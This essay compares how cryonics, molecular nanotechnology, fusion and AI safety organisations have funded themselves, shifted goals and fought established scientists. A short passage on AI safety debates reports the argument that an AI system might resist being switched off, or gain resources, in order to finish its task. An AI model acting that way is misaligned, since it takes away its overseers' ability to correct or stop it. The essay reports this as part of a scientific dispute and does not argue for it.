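Capital of *E* can pay out *E*(*r* − *g*) a year for ever, where *r* is the return on investments after inflation and *g* is how much faster than inflation storage costs rise. If the return is 3% and costs outpace inflation by one percentage point a year, storage in the first year must cost no more than $2,300 for a whole body and $500 for a head. A small error in either rate matters a great deal over a century.

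The real cost of storage is harder to find out. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival*, an essay by a supporter, divides the $17.3 million that the trust held in 2022 among 248 patients, or about $69,800 each. At a 3% return, that yields roughly $2,095 a year. The essay assumes that storage costs 2% of capital a year, or about $1,400, and concludes that the trust could pay for it indefinitely. That conclusion more or less follows from assuming a cost below the return. One reader also pointed out that Alcor may have to move or rebuild over the next few centuries, and that liquid nitrogen may become more expensive.

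A better test compares the trust with Alcor's own prices. If a third of the 248 patients are whole bodies, as the essay supposes, the 2022 minimums would require about $13.7 million. The trust held about a quarter more than that. This is reassuring if Alcor has set its prices correctly, but one bad year of investment returns can use up much of the margin. The main investment account fell from $18.9 million to $16.4 million during 2022.

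Old insurance policies are another weakness. A policy that covered the full price of preservation in 1990 may fall far short of it by the time the member dies, and Alcor has often preserved such members anyway. In 2011 Alcor's *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* forecast nine cases a year, seven of them underfunded by a total of $380,000, and warned that the shortfall was weakening the trust and would grow.

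Alcor's day-to-day finances have been less secure than the patients' fund. In Alcor's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplemental Information* for 2021, which accountants reviewed but did not audit, membership dues cover about a sixth of the $4.5 million spent that year. An early 2026 newsletter, excerpted by Fight Aging!, describes the trust as "very healthy" but says that funding for operations has had trouble keeping pace. The two cannot be separated completely, because even if the trust pays for liquid nitrogen, Alcor needs staff to pour it. The accounts also treat the original trust as under Alcor's control, because Alcor's board appoints the trustees. The arrangement probably protects the money better from outsiders than from a future board that is desperate for cash.

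The Cryonics Institute charges much less than Alcor. *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, a comparison of prices in late 2025, gives the institute's fee as $28,000 or $35,000, without a standby team. The institute puts the roughly $20,000 left after the procedure into long-term investments, which it does not keep separate from its operating money. At 3%, that yields $600 a year. Either the institute stores bodies far more cheaply than Alcor expects to, or it is relying on new members and donations.

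To last, Alcor gave up being cheap and easy to join. Robert Ettinger had hoped that freezing the dead would become normal. In 2022 Alcor was adding $50,000 to the price when someone arranged preservation for a person who had never joined, and it usually will not start unless the money is certain. It also spends much more on keeping people frozen than on researching how to revive them. At the end of 2019 the two trusts held about $18 million, including $190,000 in a research account, although Alcor has had larger research funds elsewhere. I would not call this goal displacement, because nobody can revive a patient who has thawed, but an organisation could keep patients frozen for centuries without getting any closer to reviving them.

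### Foresight changes the subject

The Foresight Institute grew up around Eric Drexler's ideas, but it had few members and, unlike cryonics organisations, no patients, so it was free to follow its interests and its donors. In an appeal for donations, *Foresight Challenge Grant for 2004*, the institute declared its initial goal achieved and announced a second stage, to make molecular nanotechnology happen sooner.

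The second stage did not last long. In a May 2005 press release, *Foresight Nanotech Institute Adopts New Mission* (Foresight Institute, 2005), the institute again declared success, saying it had "largely succeeded" in educating the public and policymakers about nanotechnology. It would now concentrate on near- and medium-term uses, such as clean energy and clean water, and it added "Nanotech" to its name. Its president, Scott Mize, said in an interview, *New insights for Foresight* (Forman, 2005), that the institute had adopted the term "productive nanosystems" partly to "wipe the slate clean" of what people associated with molecular nanotechnology. He said Drexler would be an honoured founding member of a "much bigger tent". The institute had also offered a $250,000 prize for building certain nanoscale devices, but Mize thought the goal was too distant for the prize to work.

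Mize also told Forman that the institute would do nothing unrelated to nanotechnology. By 2016 it had gone back to its old name, the Foresight Institute, and was describing its field as nanotechnology, AI, biotechnology and similar developments. Its audited accounts for 2024 (Foresight Institute, 2026) list $1.52 million for an AI safety programme, the largest single item and 41% of all spending. At the end of that year it held $1.42 million that donors had reserved for AI safety and $2.03 million for research on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into a computer. Its nanotechnology prize fund held $422,000.

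In autumn 2026 Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* was offering grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, along with computing power and desks in San Francisco and Berlin. The selection criteria included how much a project would reduce existential risk from AI. The list of subjects still included automated nanotechnology and biostasis, which includes cryonics.

Whether this is goal displacement depends on the founding goal. If the goal was to bring about molecular manufacturing, the Foresight Institute has replaced it, and announced success in 2005 although no assembler had been built. The March of Dimes, by contrast, had a polio vaccine when it changed its goal. If the goal was to prepare the world for powerful technologies, the institute has stayed closer to it, since *Engines of Creation* also discussed AI and warned about dangers. Christine Peterson and Jim Bennett,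 who were there at the start, are both still listed under "Oversight" on the institute's staff page.

I find the first reading of what happened to Drexler's proposal more convincing, because the main advocate of molecular manufacturing turned to other subjects. The institute's accounts suggest that donors contributed to this change, which can happen without anybody at an organisation deciding to abandon its old aims. In 2024, nearly half of the institute's revenue came from gifts of cryptocurrency for AI safety and an endowment.

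### Closure by the government

The Fusion Energy Foundation was shut down before it had the chance to change its aims. It belonged to the network around Lyndon LaRouche, a conspiracy theorist who ran repeatedly for president, and it published two magazines about fusion. Congress had passed a law in 1980 to speed up fusion research, but the foundation wanted much faster progress still. On 21 April 1987, US marshals seized its offices near Washington and froze its bank accounts. Gellerman, in *LaRouche Crackdown Shuts Two Magazines*, reported that a judge had secretly signed an order the day before, forcing the foundation and three other LaRouche organisations into bankruptcy.

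The government was trying to collect $21 million in fines imposed because LaRouche organisations had failed to hand over documents in a credit-card fraud investigation. The US attorney conceded that the seizure was a "somewhat extraordinary remedy". Lawyers for the organisations said they were solvent, and some scientists and industry groups looked into whether the government was suppressing a publication. In 1989, more than two years after both magazines were shut, a bankruptcy judge threw out the case, finding that the government had brought it in bad faith.

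The foundation closed because of its connection with LaRouche. The raid had little to do with fusion and made little difference to fusion research, which depended on Congress and the national laboratories. Some of the foundation's people soon started another science magazine that continued its editorial line.

### MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has lasted by changing course repeatedly. After giving up its plan to hasten advanced AI, it spent some years publicising the subject, partly through an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Around the time it changed its name, it sold the conference to concentrate on mathematical research. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, because it feared they could help people build dangerous systems. In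 2020 its leaders said its main new line of research had largely failed.

In January 2024 MIRI went further, saying that research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe and that it would now put most of its effort into policy and public persuasion. It wanted governments to agree on an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. Several of its mathematical researchers left that year. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a halt in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

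Only the earliest of these changes altered MIRI's aim. Since then it has tried mathematics, secrecy and politics, all to keep superhuman AI from killing everyone. It also admitted publicly that its main research had failed. People who mostly wanted to keep the institute going would probably have kept calling the research promising, since donors would have had trouble proving them wrong.

One reason for caution is that MIRI was financially free to be honest, because in 2021 two donors gave it about $20 million in cryptocurrency, and it went six years without a public fundraiser. Another is that a goal can survive because nobody inside the organisation is willing to question it. A critic of MIRI would say that it has revised everything except Yudkowsky's belief that superhuman AI will probably be fatal. MIRI has certainly given up much of its character as a research institute, and with it some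 of its claim to be heard as a neutral technical authority.

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024. By its own account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Donors had pledged the institute millions of pounds, so it did not close for lack of money. Bostrom blamed bureaucracy. The university has said little about its reasons, so the institute's version is largely unopposed. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for racist remarks in an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. This cannot explain the freeze, which began in 2020, but it may have made the institute harder to defend.

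The Future of Humanity Institute was still doing the work it was founded to do when it closed. It had gained a good deal from Oxford's name, but being part of the university meant that Oxford could shut it down. MIRI, a separate charity, has never had the same prestige, but no university can close it. The Oxford institute's AI policy researchers left in 2021 to form an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was still operating after the institute closed.

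## Conflict with established scientists

Being part of Oxford gave the Future of Humanity Institute a respectability that cryonics and molecular manufacturing never had. Advocates of those two technologies spent decades quarrelling with cryobiologists and chemists, the scientists whose work was closest to theirs.

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for what scientists say and do to mark who counts as a scientist in their field. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he stressed that it was useful and based on experiment, but when he compared it with engineering, he stressed that it was theoretical and pursued for the sake of knowledge.

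Ordinary scientific criticism challenges a claim, which its proponent can defend with evidence, while boundary work challenges the person making it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the critic would accept the same result from someone else. People often do both at once, and boundary work is sometimes fair. For example, patients cannot check every medical claim themselves, so they rely on doctors to expel quacks.

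### Muehlhauser's explanation for slow growth

In his 2017 study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser suggested how such conflicts might have kept cryonics and molecular nanotechnology small. Advocates wrote for the general public before doing much technical work. The press coverage irritated cryobiologists and chemists, who thought their own research deserved it more, and some of them wrongly suspected that it was bringing the advocates a lot of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of cryobiology and chemistry, although these were the obvious places to look for recruits and research funds. The scientists then used boundary work to keep the advocates out.

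Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this mattered. He acknowledged that doubts about whether the dead could be revived or assemblers built might entirely explain the slow growth. If so, the hostility and the slow growth would have occurred together without either causing the other. He also had only two cases, and both had gone badly. A better test would include people who courted the public early and still did well with scientists. Gerard O'Neill's space colonies made the news before *Physics Today* published them, and NASA still took them seriously. He is only a partial example, though, because he was already a respected physicist with calculations to show.

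### Cryobiologists and cryonicists

Cryonicists and cryobiologists were on good terms at first, according to *Cold War* (Darwin 1991), a history by a cryonicist who calls himself one of the "generals" in the conflict. Armand Karow, who studied the freezing of rat hearts, accepted a grant from the Cryonics Society of New York and wrote a column for its newsletter. In July 1968 an officer of the society phoned Arthur Rowe, later one of the sternest critics of cryonics, to ask how to freeze its first patient. The officer recalled that Rowe was friendly and gave practical advice. Five cryobiologists still sat on the cryonics societies' scientific council in March 1969, seven years after Robert Ettinger's book first appeared, so publicity alone had not turned them against cryonics.

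The mood changed around 1970, when colleagues pressed the council's cryobiologists to resign. Darwin says cryonicists kept their own criticism mild until the mid-1970s. If he is right, the exclusion began before the disparagement in cryonics, contrary to Muehlhauser's order. But Darwin was partisan. Muehlhauser's examples of exclusion also come from a cryonicist's history and closely match Darwin's, so the two accounts do not confirm each other.

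#### The bylaw

The best-documented act of exclusion is a bylaw that the Society for Cryobiology, the field's professional body, adopted in September 1982. The text, which appears in the society's *Bylaws* (1995), allowed the board, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse, suspend or expel people whose conduct it considered harmful to the society, including anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". Members facing expulsion had 14 days' notice and could petition against it. The whole membership had voted on the new bylaws by post, and the magazine *Cryonics* (1983) admitted that the vote "went heavily against us", so opposition to cryonics extended beyond the society's leaders.

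The members approved a policy statement at the same time. A 1981 draft had said that encouraging people to pay for freezing in the hope of revival "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". The adopted version, which *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) reproduces from Alcor's website, did not mention fraud and called freezing the dead "an act of faith, not science". The society removed the bylaw in December 2017 and revised the statement in 2018. According to an update to Darwin's article, the revised statement calls preservation "an act of speculation or hope, not science" and places it outside the society's purview, which is slightly milder than the wording adopted 36 years earlier.

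#### What the board did with its power

Darwin also quotes the minutes of a June 1985 board meeting. The board told the editor of the society's journal not to print two abstracts that cryonicists had presented at the annual meeting, because publication "would be detrimental to the Society for Cryobiology". Ten members voted in favour and one abstained. The research was about cooling dogs and replacing their blood, not freezing the dead, and the researchers had agreed to leave out their cryonics affiliations. James Southard, the society's vice-president, later said on television that peer reviewers had found the work was not "bona fide science", but the minutes Darwin quotes give a different reason, which suggests that the decision was boundary work.

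About a year after the meeting, the cryobiologist Peter Mazur, a director of the society, asked its lawyer how to keep "body-freezers" out without being sued. He was not much concerned about people who believed in cryonics privately and otherwise behaved as normal cryobiologists. The hardest cases for him were people who did adequate science but were publicly linked to cryonics. Mazur feared that a link with cryonics would damage his colleagues' careers and drive members away, and he objected to cryonicists charging for an unproven procedure.

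Darwin is the only source for the minutes and the letter, but he gives dates and names that the society could have checked. Some of his other stories are hearsay. An unnamed manager told him that a president of the society had threatened a supplier with a boycott unless it stopped selling storage vessels to cryonicists. He also says that an organ researcher, whom he does not name, faced dismissal in 1981 for having signed up for preservation.

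#### Ice inside cells

Some of the conflict was ordinary criticism, and the cryonicists did not always lose. On Australian television in 1990, the fertility scientist Alan Trounson told Darwin that ice would form inside a cryonics patient's cells and destroy them. Darwin replied that when cells cool slowly, their water moves out before it freezes. Mazur, an opponent of cryonics, had said the same in a 1984 review. Mazur found that ice forms inside the cells of embryos treated with a cryoprotectant if they cool faster than about 3 °C a minute, and Darwin put the usual rate for a cryonics patient at about 0.06 °C a minute. Darwin's reply was a good answer on ice inside cells, but it left open whether anyone could repair a brain that had dried out and been starved of oxygen.

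Hostility from cryobiologists was probably not the main reason cryonics stayed small. Nearly all the early freezings had failed long before the bylaw, for reasons that had little to do with cryobiologists. The fraud judgment over the Chatsworth vault came around the time the society was drafting its statement, so cryobiologists had a recent reason to avoid association with cryonics. The bylaw more plausibly kept trained researchers out of cryonics. Darwin believes bright young people interested in cryonics chose other careers because they could see how cryobiologists would treat them.

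### Drexler and Smalley

The dispute over molecular manufacturing took place mostly in magazines. Eric Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley had read Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and called it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology", but he came to dislike the publicity it created.

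The main objections were known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". In 1997 a scientist interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* raised both criticisms. The scientist also called the molecular nanotechnology community "a fan club", which was boundary work (an attempt to place the community outside science) rather than criticism of its ideas.

Smalley made the case against assemblers at length in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in 2001. When an atom forms a bond, the atoms around it move too, so Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all. But the fingers would be made of atoms too, and would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be sticky, so an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

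Drexler answered in an open letter, which the American Chemical Society's news magazine printed with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

- **Drexler's opening letter** said that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already guide reactions without fingers.
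- **Smalley's reply** was that a molecule has more atoms to control than a single atom does, so fingers would work even less well. If the assembler used something like an enzyme, it would need water, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. If it did not need water, it would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".
- **Drexler's second letter** said that his design had no enzymes and was more like a factory, with conveyors and computer-controlled arms. In a liquid, molecules collide at random and often react in unwanted ways. Arms could keep the wrong molecules apart and press the right ones together at the best angle. The atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different ingredients or a different product.
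- **Smalley's closing letter** accepted that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". The atoms have to follow a particular path, and an arm controls only a few of their possible movements. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably in this way was "a very, very short list".

Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* points out that chemists had known since 1984 that many work without it. In June 2004 Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*.

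Smalley's argument about the short list is much better. Building a product atom by atom requires extraordinary reliability, since one mistake in a million would leave about a thousand errors in a part with a billion atoms. Drexler's calculations suggested that well-chosen reactions could be reliable enough, but he had no working device. Experiments have given him some support by showing that at least one reaction belongs on the list, though it is slow. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a cold surface and put others back through mechanical contact alone.

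An engineer who wants public money has to give good reasons to think that a machine can be built, and most chemists found Drexler's reasons for his version of nanotechnology too weak. The New Atlantis (2004) asserted that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against it, which is fair if that means nobody had proved it impossible.

The letters also contained boundary work. Smalley told Drexler he was living in "a pretend world". He had recently read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Smalley also feared that talk of danger would reduce public support for nanotechnology. Drexler said that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be like "unilateral disarmament", which made his critics look like a threat to national security.

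Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, examined the role of "para-scientific media", the magazines that scientists read for news and debate rather than research papers. They argue that Drexler and Smalley used the chemistry magazine for boundary work, and that the magazine's staff also used the two men. Presenting them as opponents reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two extreme positions, which attracted readers and, in Kaplan and Radin's view, influenced policy and research. The magazine had asked a yes-or-no question, whether assemblers were "physically possible". It would have been more useful to ask which reactions an arm could carry out and how often they would fail.

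### Whether experts change their minds

Both disputes are weak evidence of what scientists in general think, because the people who argue in public are seldom typical. Supporters have tried to correct the impression of unanimous hostility. Biostasis' *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics* calls cryonics "a legitimate science-based endeavor" and lists signatories from cryobiology and neuroscience, but also theology, among other fields. A survey is better evidence, because only people who agree with an open letter sign it.

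For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The researchers described aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which a chemical fixative locks brain tissue in place before cooling, and asked for the probability that a successfully preserved brain "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories".

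The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The memory specialists gave a median of 30% and the others 50%, a gap that could be due to chance. Respondents also estimated the chance that someone could in theory use a preserved brain to make a computer copy that would behave just like the original. The median was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had recorded the brain's activity beforehand.

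These figures are high for an idea that cryobiologists once called a cult, but they are weak evidence about the patients at Alcor. The question was about a perfectly preserved brain, whereas real patients' brains usually go without oxygen for some time. Cryonics organisations have also mostly used cryoprotectants without the fixative. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the others responded, though the invitation did not mention preserved brains, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts replied at a higher rate. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes this kind of preservation.

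Neuroscientists had not been surveyed on these questions before, so it is impossible to say whether their opinion has shifted. Younger respondents gave somewhat higher probabilities, which might mean that estimates will rise as they replace older colleagues, or that people become more cautious with age. Respondents' own answers also correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses about what other neuroscientists would say. Many sceptics and many optimists evidently thought that most of their colleagues agreed with them, and in a field like this a few outspoken opponents can be mistaken for a consensus.

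### Fusion's advocates were the scientists

Fusion scientists never had to win over hostile scientists in a neighbouring field, because they already worked within physics. Darwin complained in 1991 that the world had spent $20 billion on fusion over 40 years without knowing whether it would ever be practical, and that established physicists had gladly taken the money. The comparison with cryonics is a little unfair, since fusion researchers had measured steady improvements in their machines. But being speculative did not make fusion disreputable.

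Fusion's critics were often fusion researchers themselves. Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped run its fusion centre, argued in 1983 that the reactors then planned would be too large, complicated and expensive for any power company to want. Other fusion researchers resented this, but they could not plausibly call him an outsider, so they had to respond to his argument about the reactors.

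Fusion physicists also had to defend the boundaries of their field. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference, before publishing their results, that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. The publicity annoyed physicists, but many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment. Most failed, and largely for that reason "cold fusion" became disreputable within months. Cryonicists' central claim, that future doctors will revive today's patients, may take a century to test. When a claim cannot yet be tested, the reputation of the people making it matters much more.

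### AI researchers and AI safety

AI safety started in much the same position as cryonics. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees placed two writers who expected superhuman AI "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and compared their belief to the Christian Rapture. Burden et al., who report this, consider his scepticism reasonable because the field then had no formal theory or observations to support such large claims. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

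The AI safety community also made the mistakes that Muehlhauser describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were widely read before there were many experiments, and Yudkowsky was often scornful of academic research on AI. But established scientists did not permanently exclude the community. In 2012 Rees himself helped found a Cambridge centre that studies AI risk, among other dangers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, became a prominent advocate of safety research. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated some of the community's worries as problems for ordinary machine-learning experiments. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when doing so would let it cross a room faster.

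It probably also helped that the main machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, who would therefore find it hard to do what the cryobiologists' board did in 1985. The companies building AI also hired safety researchers, whereas no cryobiology laboratory had a commercial reason to hire a cryonicist.

Bioethics may be a better precedent for AI safety than cryonics. Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy describes how philosophers and theologians took over medical ethics in the United States after doctors had neglected it. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. AI researchers had similarly paid little attention to what might happen if they succeeded, so outsiders could take up the question. Cryonicists had no such opening because cryobiologists already worked on freezing living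 tissue.

#### The extinction statement and the surveys

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Cryobiologists have never given cryonics comparable support. The statement made the worry respectable, but signing it did not commit anyone to a view of how likely extinction was or what to do about it. The signatories were also self-selected, and the company leaders among them may have had business reasons to want their products seen as powerful.

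Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, receiving 352 responses in 2016 and 2,778 in late 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from about half to 70%. But the median respondent in both years gave a 5% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. In 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 15% of those invited replied, and people who think a lot about AI's future may have been more willing to do so.

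A smaller survey suggests that many AI researchers have not studied the arguments closely. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and gaining resources. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

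#### Criticism of the community

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community produces its knowledge through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions that reinforce one another. A student might find the subject on a forum, take career advice from an organisation with the same outlook, win a prize judged by members of the community, and then do research funded by the same few donors. Ahmed and colleagues worry that moral convictions and claims of fact become hard to separate in such a setting, even as the claims gain influence over policy.

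Some people inside the community partly agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts. Their most common criticisms were that the field relies too much on theory, is insular, and puts people off with weird or extreme views. They disagreed about a good deal, including the usual story of a misaligned AI taking over, which seven broadly accepted and two explicitly rejected. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and could not recruit anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so these numbers don't measure how common each view is. Still, they suggest that the community is less uniform than one might expect from its shared institutions.

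Outside critics make different arguments. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign the statement, says that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can build suitable limits into machines. The usual reply, which Burden et al. trace to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is that a machine without such a desire might still resist being switched off, because it could not otherwise finish its task. Engineers also cannot write a goal directly into today's systems, which they shape mainly through training. This is an ordinary scientific dispute, and experiments on real systems can help settle it.

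Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the community's origins. In a 2024 paper they trace the pursuit of superhuman AI, and much of the worry about it, to a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and Extropianism, and connect these to eugenics. They also say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. The history is relevant to whom governments should trust, but it doesn't make the ideas false. The claim about distraction is easier to test. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reported by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments studied the public, and legislators and donors may respond differently.

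Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They think this leaves time for ordinary safeguards. Their opponents reply that AI could speed up research on AI itself long before most businesses have adapted. Later that year Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points of agreement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had forecast a much faster and more dangerous transition. By contrast, most delegates at the cryobiologists' 1985 meeting would not sit with the cryonicists at dinner, according to Darwin.

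## When a government adopts the name but not the idea

Since 2001 the US government has budgeted nearly $47 billion for nanotechnology. Very little of that money has gone to molecular manufacturing, even though Eric Drexler's writing about it made the word "nanotechnology" famous.

A movement can lose control of a word like this without anybody planning it. An exciting idea makes the word popular, and researchers in neighbouring fields notice that it loosely fits their own work. Officials who want a large programme then choose a definition that covers as many of those researchers as possible. Soon most people who use the word professionally are working on something else and find the original idea embarrassing.

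### Two meanings of nanotechnology

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, and Drexler's own term in 1981 was "molecular engineering". But Drexler's *Engines of Creation* taught the public to associate nanotechnology with tiny machines that build things. By 1992 he was respectable enough for Senator Al Gore to invite him to a congressional hearing on technologies for a sustainable world, according to Reason.

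Drexler defined nanotechnology by how things are made, but the official definition goes by size. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) still uses the range of 1 to 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". A sunscreen with small enough particles can qualify, however the manufacturer makes them. An earlier official definition, reproduced in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), also listed the "ability for atomic-scale control or manipulation", which was closer to Drexler's meaning.

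Neither definition rules out an assembler, whose parts would be a few nanometres across, but both also cover much else. That breadth is useful to anyone trying to raise a large budget. In a 2025 review, the National Academies noted that defining the field by scale makes it relevant to many disciplines, and that many federal agencies support it as a result.

### The initiative and the Act

President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, in a speech at the California Institute of Technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) also dates the launch to 2000, when Clinton included the initiative in his budget request for fiscal year 2001. In December 2003, George W. Bush signed an Act that gave the existing initiative a basis in law. Open Philanthropy wrongly credits him with creating the initiative that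 year. The government had already been funding its broad version of nanotechnology for about three years when Drexler's supporters lost their fight over the Act.

The initiative coordinates agencies but does not award grants itself, and its budget is the sum of what those agencies report spending on nanotechnology. Some of the $47 billion therefore paid for chemistry and materials science that the agencies would probably have funded anyway under another name.

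At a House Science Committee hearing in April 2003, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute suggested a feasibility study of what nanotechnology could do. The House passed its nanotechnology bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health summary *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. That bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, including the main technical barriers and how long development might take.

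The final law, the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It replaced the study of molecular manufacturing with one of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Chemists already knew that molecules could arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when they form ice. A trade newsletter quoted by the Foresight Institute compared the new study to investigating whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

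The best evidence of how this happened is second-hand. Rawstern (2003), in *Molecular Nanotechnology*, collected quotations from both sides for a website that was campaigning to restore the study. In one, a writer reports a conversation with Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group. Tinker said the alliance's leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House's study was a problem, and that the government should focus on technologies with a market in the next 15 years or so. Tinker's boss, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the suggestion that a "devious cabal" had removed the work on molecular manufacturing. If Tinker's account is accurate, the critics were right that somebody had asked for the change, though such requests are ordinary lobbying for a trade group.

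### What the National Academies concluded in 2006

The National Research Council, then the working arm of the National Academies, appointed a committee for the self-assembly study. The committee quickly found that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and simple devices. It then chose to consider the broader question that Congress had dropped, whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. The people who gave presentations to the committee included an advocate of such systems, Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.

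The committee thought that simple self-assembly would fail for complex products because it can't correct mistakes. If each of *n* parts goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect product is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the error rate is one in 100,000 parts, a product of 100,000 parts has about a 37% chance of being perfect, and a product of a million parts has about a one in 22,000 chance. Cells and factories avoid this problem by removing bad components at each stage and restricting how the parts can move.

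Drexler's proposed machines might restrict movement well enough, but the committee found the idea hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of its key steps. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but it could not predict how fast such machines would work, how many errors they would make or how efficiently they would use energy. Showing on a computer that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it, and the committee said the arguments did "not yet constitute a research strategy".

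The National Research Council compared the proposal to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to current studies of space elevators. Rockets did eventually reach space, but nobody has built a space elevator. The council left open whether an assembler was possible and recommended starting with small experiments, by funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

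### How little money went to atomic precision

The initiative's cumulative total was $20.9 billion by fiscal year 2015 and about $45.5 billion by the end of 2025. The figure of nearly $47 billion also includes the president's 2026 request for $1.45 billion, about a third less than the estimated $2.12 billion for 2025.

These accounts don't show how much went to atomically precise manufacturing, officials' current term for making things with every atom in its specified place. The National Science and Technology Council divides spending into five categories, such as foundational research and infrastructure, and none of them isolates this work. The Department of Energy's *Atomically Precise Manufacturing (APM)* (2019) reports $18.2 million in grants from one of its offices, which is about 0.04% of $47 billion. Other agencies have paid for related research, but even if the true figure were ten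 times as high, it would be less than 0.5%.

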